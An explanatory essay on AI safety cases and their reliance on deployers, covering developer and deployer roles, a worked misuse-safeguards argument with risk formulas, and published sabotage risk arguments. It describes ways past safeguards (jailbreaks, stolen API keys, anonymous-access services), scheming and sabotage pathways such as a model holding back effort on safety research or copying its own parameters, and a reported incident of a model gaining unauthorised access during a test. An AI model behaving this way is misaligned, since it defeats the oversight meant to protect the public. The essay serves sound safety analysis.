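# How AI Safety Cases Depend on Careful Deployers

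## What a safety case is and who deploys an AI system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for decades for systems such as nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, researchers and some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have adapted the method to AI. The company that builds a model is often not the one that deploys it. Customers build models into their own products, programmers let models run commands on their computers, and anyone can run a model whose parameters the builder has published. Part of the safety argument may depend on whether these people watch what the system does, limit what it can access and check its work.

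### The parts of the argument

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a delivery van is safe enough to sell. The top claim is that the van is acceptably safe for carrying goods on paved roads, which are its operating environment. Engineers break this into sub-claims, such as that the loaded van stops within a set distance and stays upright in a sharp turn, and support each with evidence, such as the results of braking and tilt tests. The test drivers centred the load and kept below a certain speed, so the argument also depends on the assumptions that owners will load the van evenly and stay below that speed. If an owner crosses a ploughed field with the load on one side, the test results are still valid but don't apply to that use, and someone would have to make a new case for it.

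*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches each for an imaginary AI model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who attacked the system. The scope covers access (anyone with a free account can send the model requests) and supervision (an AI assistant watches activity and flags suspected rule breaches to a member of staff). It also allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

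The entries on access and supervision describe people and procedures around the model, so testing the model alone could not confirm them. An AI model's operating environment is also much less restricted than a paved road. Buhl and colleagues expect that it will often be open-ended use by very many people.

### From nuclear plants to AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following set design rules. Buhl and colleagues report that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. In a safety case, the company must argue that its system is safe, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument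 convinces them. Practitioners mostly think the method works, though Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence either way.

The method reached AI in 2024, when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out how a developer could argue that an advanced model will not cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues published on the subject some months later, and the British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda that year. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote them into its rules as an "assessable argument" that a corporate body must approve before general release. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company prepares a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". At this level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone carry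 out a chemical or biological attack. Google reviews the case before releasing the model outside the company and may revise it afterwards as incidents are reported.

Anthropic publishes a document similar to a safety case, the Risk Report, which covers all its deployed models and assesses their capabilities together with their safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European guidance also asks developers to give their reasons for releasing a model. The paper leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

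Feakins and colleagues object that work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the moment of release, whereas in older industries a safety case covers a system from the start of development until its retirement. Their criticism matters here because release is when many of the decisions about a model pass from its developer to other people.

### Three kinds of argument and what each needs from a deployer

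Clymer and colleagues explain their main kinds of argument with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk, is in jail, or is firmly committed to obeying the law. The corresponding claims about an AI system are that it is incapable of causing the harm, that safeguards prevent the harm, and that the system can be trusted not to cause it.

To show that a model is incapable of causing a harm, testers list the ways in which users or the model itself could cause it if nothing restrained them. They design harmless stand-in tasks, such as questions about weapons development, and train the model on human demonstrations of those tasks. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not do the harmful tasks either. Clymer and colleagues want this argument to hold even if the developer published the model without restrictions,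 so it does not depend on a careful deployer. Developers must still estimate how much other people could improve the model with more training or better tools, so they look for a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

In an argument from safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, the developer concedes that the model might be dangerous if unrestrained. Testers act as a user or a model trying to get past the safeguards, and the developer argues that these attempts fail. The deployer's role depends on who operates the safeguard. A filter on the developer's own servers keeps working no matter how careless the customer is. But the deployer may have to supply other safeguards, such as a limit on which files the system can open, or a person who reads the code the system writes before it goes into a product. Control arguments also require the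 developer to keep the model's parameters secure, since anyone who had them could run the model without the safeguards.

The argument from trust looks at first as though it needs no deployer either. But it too requires secure parameters, and it requires the model to go on behaving in use as it did in testing. Real use may differ from the tests, and a rare input may set off a failure that the testers never saw. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer can rule out such failures in every copy of a model. They turn instead to designs in which other systems catch individual failures while the developer keeps track of how often these occur. Somebody has to do that watching, so a trust argument of this sort brings monitoring back in. (They add a fourth kind, in which trusted AI advisers vouch for another system, but it depends on first showing that the advisers deserve trust.)

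Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would first argue that their models were incapable of serious harm, then rely on safeguards as models grew stronger. This is now happening. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), several developers can no longer use their test results to rule out a high risk of biological misuse. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect arguments from incapability to fail for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth of the OpenAI agents involved in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safety cases then depend more on safeguards, so it matters more who runs them.

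### Developer, deployer and user in four settings

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the model into use, and the user is whoever sends it requests. One party can hold several roles. A developer-run control is a safeguard that the developer operates, and a deployer-run control is one that works only if the deployer sets it up and keeps it running.

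When a developer runs its own chatbot, it is also the deployer. It sees the conversations, decides who may have an account, and can have its staff review suspicious cases.

When a customer builds a product on a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer and the deployer are different organizations. For example, an insurer might send its clients' questions to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The insurer is then the deployer. The developer can still inspect the requests, but it may not know who wrote them or what the insurer does with the answers.

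An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. When an agent works on a programmer's machine, the model usually runs on the developer's servers, but its actions happen on a computer owned by the programmer or an employer. Many agents show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the next action, but the developer cannot control how carefully that person reads it.

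Barrett and colleagues worked through an example of this kind with an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. It would have to set the agent's permissions, monitor the code it produces, watch for attacks on the company's other computer systems, and redesign the robots to withstand any harmful code that got through. If Google updated the model, RobotCorp would have to check its safety case again before letting the new version merge code. Barrett and colleagues could not make a safety case for general use of the model across the company. They narrowed the plan to one product team and added controls, but in the end decided to invest in better controls and more evidence instead of deploying the agent.

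In the last setting, the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, and the deployer is whoever runs the copy. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's parameters may let people remove any safeguard the developer trained into the model or deployed with it.

| Setting | Who can monitor | Who can limit access | Who can provide human review |
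|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot the developer runs | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff, for flagged conversations |
| Customer's product on the developer's servers | Developer, for requests that reach its servers; customer, for its own users and for what the product does | Developer, for the customer's account; customer, for its users and for the data and tools the product can reach | Developer's staff, for flagged requests; customer, for decisions based on the answers |
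| Agent on a programmer's machine | Developer, for traffic to and from the model; programmer or employer, for files, commands and network activity | Developer, for the account and default settings; programmer or employer, for the agent's permissions on the machine | Programmer, at the permission prompt; employer, when colleagues check the code |
| Downloaded model | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

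The table shows who could run each control, not who actually does. The Singapore AI Safety Institute observes that some organisations that deploy AI lack effective safety measures and that audits of these measures are uncommon.

### Deployment conditions

A deployment condition is a fact about how a system is used that must be true for the safety case to hold. Two examples are that the van stays on paved roads and that RobotCorp's engineers monitor the agent's code. Clymer and colleagues make justifying these conditions a separate step, which the developer must complete before analysing how the model behaves. For example, the developer must justify the claim that companies with permission to train the model further will follow the terms of service.

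Developers do this with varying care, so it helps to grade the result. A condition earns the best grade if the developer has both stated it and given evidence that it holds. For the claim that outsiders will not steal a model's parameters, Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent auditors test the developer's defences by attacking them. The equivalent for the terms of service would be to check what customers do.

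A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 illustrates both of the weaker grades. Its top claim is that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. One premise is that people under "default oversight" cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind infers from this that a model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, but it gives no evidence for the premise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team led by Stephen Barrett, found no case studies or formal analysis supporting the premise and offered counter-examples. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security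 company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both incidents required only a privileged position and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

The same case leaves other conditions unstated. Google DeepMind limits its claim to "internal deployment" but does not specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether the term covered all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. In fairness, they also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had meant it only as research.

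The weaker grades can be hard to tell apart. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point because the developer acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not state them. For a deployer, this is hardly better than not mentioning the assumptions at all, because a deployer can't meet a condition without knowing what it is.

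The argument assumes Google DeepMind's own supervision, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is arguably an argument from safeguards, though it is not presented as one, and that "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". RobotCorp also could not have relied on the argument because it covers only severe harm, which the external reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, while RobotCorp's limit for losses was $10 million. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply each model with a component safety case, a document that lists the assumptions of use and the duties they place on the customer, as makers of safety-critical parts in other industries do. Frontier developers do not currently provide one, so their customers have to work out the conditions for themselves.

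## How deployment conditions enter the argument: a worked safety case

To find the deployment conditions in an argument from safeguards, it helps to follow one from its top claim down to its evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for an imaginary developer that offers an AI assistant through an API. It covers this one kind of argument in much more detail than the 2024 paper with the robber and the diamond, which Joshua Clymer also led. It includes a mathematical model of risk for calculating how much a gap in the safeguards would matter. The AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, describes it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one way to make such an argument, but not the only one.

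The imaginary developer has tested its assistant without safeguards and found that it would give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low, not that the assistant is incapable of the harm. Clymer and colleagues don't specify the harm, which a developer might measure in expected deaths per year or in financial damage. They worry about novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice who works towards the harm for more than two weeks counts as making an attempt.

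### The claims and their evidence

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise the risk of a chosen class of harms above a threshold | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1 | The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2 | If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 together |
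| C2.1 | The developer will correct the deployment within one month of finding that risk is rising towards the threshold | The developer's written policies |
| C2.2 | The developer's tests do not underestimate the risk one month ahead | The design of the tests, a model of risk and expert judgement |
| C2.3 | The estimated risk one month ahead is below the threshold, so a correction within a month keeps it there | The definition of the threshold |
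| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is in use | The developer's written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards |

C1 greatly narrows the case by setting aside skilled attackers, other routes to the harm, and the possibility that the assistant causes the harm by itself. Most of the detailed work supports C2.2, which covers how the developer measures its safeguards and converts the measurements into a risk estimate.

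### What it costs to get past the safeguards

The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, automated checks that label text as allowed or blocked, screen every request and answer. The developer also checks users' identities to make it hard for people it has banned to open new accounts. It suspends, then warns, then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and in the worst cases a staff member reviews the record and reports them to the authorities. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the safeguards, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers to resist the jailbreaks it has learned about.

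The developer runs all of these controls, and customers don't have to set anything up. But the case still depends on careful deployers, because the classifiers only check requests that reach the developer's servers, and the identity checks and bans only apply to the account holder.

To measure the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps on the route to harm. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its system, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. It also records how long each attacker took. The result is a curve that relates the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

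Bans make this awkward to test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to attack anything else. So in the main test, the developer tells attackers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

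Clymer and colleagues try to overestimate the risk at each step. The attackers are more skilled than a typical novice and earn large bonuses for success. They own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might be tempted to go easy on it. They can also choose the easiest requests first, whereas a real novice would need particular answers at particular times.

### From effort to risk

The model treats safeguards as a cost in time. A persistent novice may eventually get each answer, but many novices will give up before then. The developer wants to know the uplift, the extra risk of harm that arises because the assistant is available. In slightly simplified notation, the formulas are:

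U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals run from zero to infinity. "Pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| U | Uplift from the assistant with safeguards | Calculated |
| R_none, R_post | Expected damage per year with no assistant, and with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated |
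| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| t | Time spent on an attempt | Varies |
| T, f_T(t) | T is the time a novice invests, which differs from one novice to another; f_T(t) is its probability density, which shows how common each length of time is | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no assistant | Expert judgement |
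| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the assistant and no safeguards | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the assistant and its safeguards | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E |
| r | Number of harmful requests fulfilled so far | Varies |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, which also varies between people | The red team's results |

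Each integral gives the average chance of success across novices who persist for different lengths of time. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

In their formula for risk with no assistant, Clymer and colleagues use p_pre, the curve for the assistant without safeguards. This appears to be a slip for p_none, which they define for exactly this case. With p_pre, the model would measure uplift against an unsafeguarded assistant instead of no assistant. Any safeguard that slowed novices down would then make the uplift negative, as if releasing the assistant reduced harm.

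The last formula adjusts the success curve for the time lost to safeguards. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and makes two a day, so the work takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another 45 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 75. The risk then depends on how many novices would persist for 75 days rather than 30.

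Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". They assume that causing the harm takes at least two weeks, that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly, and that attempts are independent. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Finally, they assume that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that developers who choose every value cautiously may be "crying wolf".

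### One month to respond

An estimate made before release can go out of date, because after release many more people will look for ways past the safeguards, and some will publish what they find. The developer therefore adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is in use, and lets the team search the internet and black markets for new methods. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month, either by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

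Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, someone releases a universal jailbreak, which makes the assistant answer every request as if it had no safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and then advance at the faster, unsafeguarded rate. Risk rises quickly and eventually levels off higher than before. With the example settings, risk takes three months after the jailbreak to exceed the threshold, so a response within one month is in time.

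The month allowed for the correction starts only when the developer notices the problem. Since the total is three months, the developer has to notice within two. Both periods are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and the three months depend on the settings. They also assume that the jailbreak does not attract additional attempts, although a well-publicised one might. A month would be far too slow if a novice could cause the harm within days of getting the answers, and they leave that problem open.

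Anthropic had to make a correction of this kind in June 2026, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1, with a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases.

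This supports C2.1 to some extent. Anthropic could cut off access at once, and it fixed a known weakness in under three weeks. But a government order set the deadline, and outside researchers had found the weakness. Anthropic also judged the weakness minor, since less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The episode therefore gives little idea of how quickly a developer would notice and fix a universal jailbreak.

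### Which claims depend on deployment

C2 is the claim that risk will stay below the threshold *if* the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies. The red team, the formulas and the simulation all support this conditional claim. C3 is the claim that the safeguards do stay in place. If C3 is false, C2 can still be true, but it no longer supports the top claim.

The evidence for C3 is thinner than the evidence for C2. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's policies and add that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". They state the condition openly, which makes it possible to check, but the policies only commit the developer to keeping the safeguards running. A real developer could also supply records showing that it has kept them running, the results of attempts to steal the model's parameters, and a list of customers who receive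 the model with some safeguards switched off.

The word "removing" is also too narrow, because an outsider can avoid a safeguard without removing it. Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A safety case for that arrangement would need to show that the partners control who uses Mythos 5, since an outsider who got access through them would face fewer safeguards. This is a condition on the deployers, not the developer.

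The developer itself may also change the safeguards. Fable 5's classifier originally sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions then triggered the fallback about 85% less often. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for both good and harm. The change is clearly an improvement for users with harmless questions, but the safety case needs new measurements to establish whether it is one under C3, because the red team tested a classifier that Anthropic no longer uses.

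Clymer and colleagues limit their case to models that users access through the developer's servers. C3 would fail for an open-weight model as soon as it was released.

### When some attempts avoid the safeguards

The risk model can be extended to show how large a gap would defeat the case. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. The average chance of success is 0.5% with no assistant, 0.75% with the safeguarded assistant, and 5% with the assistant and no safeguards. The expected harm per year is then 100, 150 and 1,000 units. Subtracting the 100 units that would occur without the assistant gives an uplift of 50 units if the safeguards apply to every attempt and 900 if they apply to none.

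Let the threshold for uplift be 100 units. If all attempts meet the safeguards, the case succeeds with a margin of 50. Now let a share s of attempts go through an unguarded route to the same model. Since the attempts are independent and their expected harms add up, the uplift is a weighted average:

U(s) = 50(1 − s) + 900s = 50 + 850s

This exceeds 100 when s is greater than 50/850, or about 6%. With 20 attempts a year, an average of one unguarded attempt would bring the uplift to 92.5 units, just below the threshold, and an average of two would bring it to 135.

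Even if the developer made the safeguards so good that guarded attempts gained nothing from the assistant, the uplift would be 900s, and the case would still fail once s passed 11%. The case also depends on how much harm the model could do without safeguards. With the original safeguards and an unguarded uplift of 300 units instead of 900, the case would hold until s reached 20%. At 3,000 units, it would fail before s reached 2%. A developer whose models become more dangerous therefore has to close more of the unguarded routes to keep the uplift from rising.

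Many real gaps are partial. An attacker who uses someone else's account still faces the classifiers but has little to fear from a ban. Suppose the uplift would be 200 units if every attempt were made this way. If 30% of attempts are made this way and the rest face every safeguard, the uplift is 95 units. If another 1% of attempts then face no safeguards instead of all of them, the uplift rises to 103.5 units and the case fails, although neither gap alone would have made it fail.

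The example holds the total number of attempts fixed. An easy route might also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, which would make the uplift higher.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similarly demanding result for cyberattacks by a different calculation. It multiplies the expected harm from a model by a number for how the model is released. The number is 1 for public access through an API, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download. Unlike s, which is a share of attempts, this number compares whole methods of release. Under the paper's central assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level for public API access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

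Anterola and colleagues chose these inputs for illustration, so the figure is a target for auditors to test against, not a finding about any real system. They think their evidence is weakest on how well different release conditions work. To fill this gap, auditors would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often attackers evade monitoring or take over accounts, and whether people get access through intermediaries. A developer would need much the same information to estimate s.

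### Why attackers look for the gap

The share s is the fraction of attempts to cause harm that go through an unguarded route, which can differ widely from the fraction of all users who take one. Suppose a million people use the assistant and 10,000 of them, or 1%, reach it by an unguarded route. If novices who want to cause harm chose their route as everyone else does, s would also be 1% and the uplift would be 58.5 units. But safeguards that a student rarely notices could delay such a novice by weeks, which is a strong reason to look for another route. If five of the 20 attempts each year go through the unguarded route, s is 25% and the uplift is 262.5 units. The safety case then fails badly, even though 99% of users are still on the guarded route.

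A version of a model can also attract a smaller share of misuse attempts than its share of use. If a developer gives a less guarded version only to hospitals and security firms that vet their staff, that version might account for a tenth of all use and almost none of the misuse attempts. The case for restricted access depends on that smaller share, and on the customers' care in keeping other people out.

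Attackers do try to avoid identity checks and bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes services that give them anonymous access to paid models, and automated systems that register new accounts as old ones are closed. With such services, a ban may delay an attacker for much less time than the safety case assumes. Other attackers use a real customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, stole API keys, the codes that identify a customer's account, and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the identity check was done on the customer rather than the attacker, and a ban falls on the customer.

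There is less direct evidence that attackers move to models with weaker safeguards. In the same report, Anthropic described misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly all of it involved the company's less capable models. In the only case involving the Fable or Mythos class, someone was illicitly copying a model's abilities. Attackers may have been avoiding the stronger safeguards. But Fable 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable, so they can't show what share of attackers use each model.

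Attackers have a large incentive to switch models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of defeating a model's safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. FAR.AI expects that an attacker will try other models if one refuses.

Attempts that move to another company's model don't count towards s. In the formulas, they are part of the risk that would exist without this developer's assistant. The developer's safety case can therefore succeed even if the attacker succeeds with a different tool, which is a limit of any safety case about a single model.

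Unguarded routes also have drawbacks for attackers. Attackers increasingly experiment with running open models on their own machines to avoid moderation and bans, but Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* describes this as "aspirational but limited". Running a model takes hardware and skill, and the novices in the safety case have little money. If the unguarded model is weaker, or a novice can't get it to work properly, it adds much less than the 900 units in the example.

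An attacker can also combine guarded and unguarded models. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing, which they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages. This conflicts with the assumption that novices send the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. A person could ask a guarded model the innocent-looking questions and an unguarded model the rest, and the guarded model's developer would see nothing worth blocking. Simply dividing attempts into guarded and unguarded would then understate the uplift.

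### Accidents follow ordinary use

The 2025 safety case covers only misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes between safeguards that prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and those that prevent malfunctions or limit the damage, such as detecting false answers. Gaps in the controls affect accidents differently from misuse, because accidents don't involve someone searching for a gap.

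The same invented numbers can illustrate accidental harm, with 50 units a year if every deployer uses the proper controls and 900 if none do. The expected harm is still a weighted average, but the weight is now the share of ordinary use that lacks the controls. If that share is 1%, the expected harm is 58.5 units a year, well below the threshold of 100. Careless deployers add accidental harm in proportion to their share of use, so a small group of them adds little. With misuse, the same 1% could be enough to defeat the safety case, because it might include a quarter of the attempts.

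However, carelessness can be very common. If half of all use lacked the controls, the expected accidental harm would be 475 units. The proportional rule also assumes that careless deployers use the system for the same things as careful ones. But a company that doesn't check an agent's work may also give the agent access to its most important files, and would then add more harm than its share of use suggests.

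The controls that prevent accidents are also more often run by the deployer. A classifier on the developer's servers screens for dangerous requests, but an agent can delete the wrong database while carrying out a harmless one. Preventing that may require limiting the agent's permissions or having a person check the command before it runs.

Surveys of how ordinary companies use AI are therefore more informative about accidents than about misuse. If a survey found that a third of companies let agents run without supervision, that figure would be close to what one would put into an accident model. It would help little in estimating s, which depends on where the few people who intend harm go. Careless deployers do affect s when they make it easier for someone else to misuse the model. A company that fails to protect its API key may never misuse the model or have an accident with it, but it can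 still give an attacker an account that the developer trusts.

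## What developers' published safety arguments say about outside use

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety arguments about real models. Much of this material addresses the danger that a model causes harm without anyone asking it to, rather than the danger of misuse. To catch such harm, someone has to watch what the model does, and when the model is used outside the developer's company, that person may work for a customer.

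### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying the results of safety research. Anthropic leaves out harm that people deliberately cause with the model, and concludes that the risk of sabotage is "very low but not negligible".

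Anthropic argues that its usual training is unlikely to give a model "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which are harmful aims that the model would pursue across many situations. It reports that its alignment tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is too poor at long plans, and at reasoning without leaving a written trace, to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

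Only the claim about long plans mentions safeguards, but the safety argument depends on them more than this suggests. Anthropic admits that its tests might miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, and it relies on safeguards to contain the remaining risk. Inside Anthropic, an automated monitor samples at least a tenth of most employees' work with the company's coding agent, and people review code before it enters shared codebases. For outside users, Anthropic has no monitoring aimed at sabotage, only the ordinary ways for users and researchers to report a problem.

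Anthropic then describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. Six involve the model's use inside Anthropic. In one, the model holds back effort on safety research, and in another it copies its own parameters to an outside server. The remaining two pathways are sabotage of research at other AI developers and manipulation of decisions in major governments. Anthropic concentrates on internal use because its staff give models powerful access earliest and because sabotage there could do the most damage to the future course of AI. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it shows only that outside use is the smaller part of the risk, so the two outside pathways still need their own argument.

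### Other AI developers and governments

Anthropic rates each reason for thinking a pathway unlikely as a strong, moderate or weak "mitigating factor". For sabotage at other AI developers, it gives moderate weight to its finding that the model has no consistent harmful goals, and to the chance that the other developer's staff would notice signs of sabotage, either in the model's visible reasoning or because the model acted clumsily. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing frontier models, but it rates this factor as weak because privacy limits how far it can enforce the rule.

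For governments, Anthropic rates the model's lack of harmful goals as a strong factor. It gives moderate weight to its belief that governments adopt new technology cautiously and won't let a model shape important decisions. It repeats, in almost the same words, its expectation that the people operating the model would have a fairly good chance of noticing sabotage, but this time it rates the factor as weak and does not explain the difference. Perhaps AI researchers read a model's reasoning more closely than officials do, but Anthropic offers no evidence of how closely either group reads it. Its experience with its own staff gives reason for doubt, because when they reviewed an agent's commands before running them, the review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task.

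Anthropic also lists conditions that its conclusions depend on. One is that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic would reconsider if it gained credible evidence of any AI system in that role in a government that uses Claude. That stated trigger makes the condition unusually clear. But Anthropic concedes that it has little visibility into government use, so a government could break the condition long before Anthropic found out.

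Another condition is that at least 25 technical staff can see what the model does wherever one of the pathways clearly applies. Read literally, this covers a ministry or a rival developer as well as Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic doesn't say how it would count staff at outside organizations.

### Silence from users as evidence

Deployers also affect Anthropic's case for trusting its training, which appears to concern only the model. One reason Anthropic gives is that people used earlier models very widely, including for important work, and no warning signs of harmful goals appeared. In settings it does not monitor, Anthropic expects to hear about a significant fraction of the most serious incidents from the people affected, who can press a thumbs-down button, send an email or complain on social media. It also estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers are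 looking for serious misbehaviour in its models at any given time.

For these reasons, the absence of bad reports has some value as evidence, but only if outsiders notice misbehaviour and report it. A later discovery shows that this does not always happen. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the outside partner's test environment connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company identified the incident only in August, after its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company had found three similar incidents in July, all in tests by the same partner.

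The January incident had therefore already happened when Anthropic wrote about the absence of warning signs. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released models and had been given a false picture of its surroundings, so the break-in is poor evidence of harmful goals. It is better evidence about reporting, because no outside report brought it to Anthropic's attention for about seven months. Anthropic later searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring about its tests and training. But the transcripts it describes came from that work and from logs of its own agents, so the search reveals little about what customers' agents do.

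### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the sabotage report twice. Anthropic shared one version on February 11, 2026, and a revised one on March 3, after reading METR's criticisms. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, grades each claim on how clearly Anthropic presents the evidence, how well the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. A problem counts as "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain and "critical" if it leads METR to reject the overall conclusion. METR found several significant problems and no critical ones, and it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

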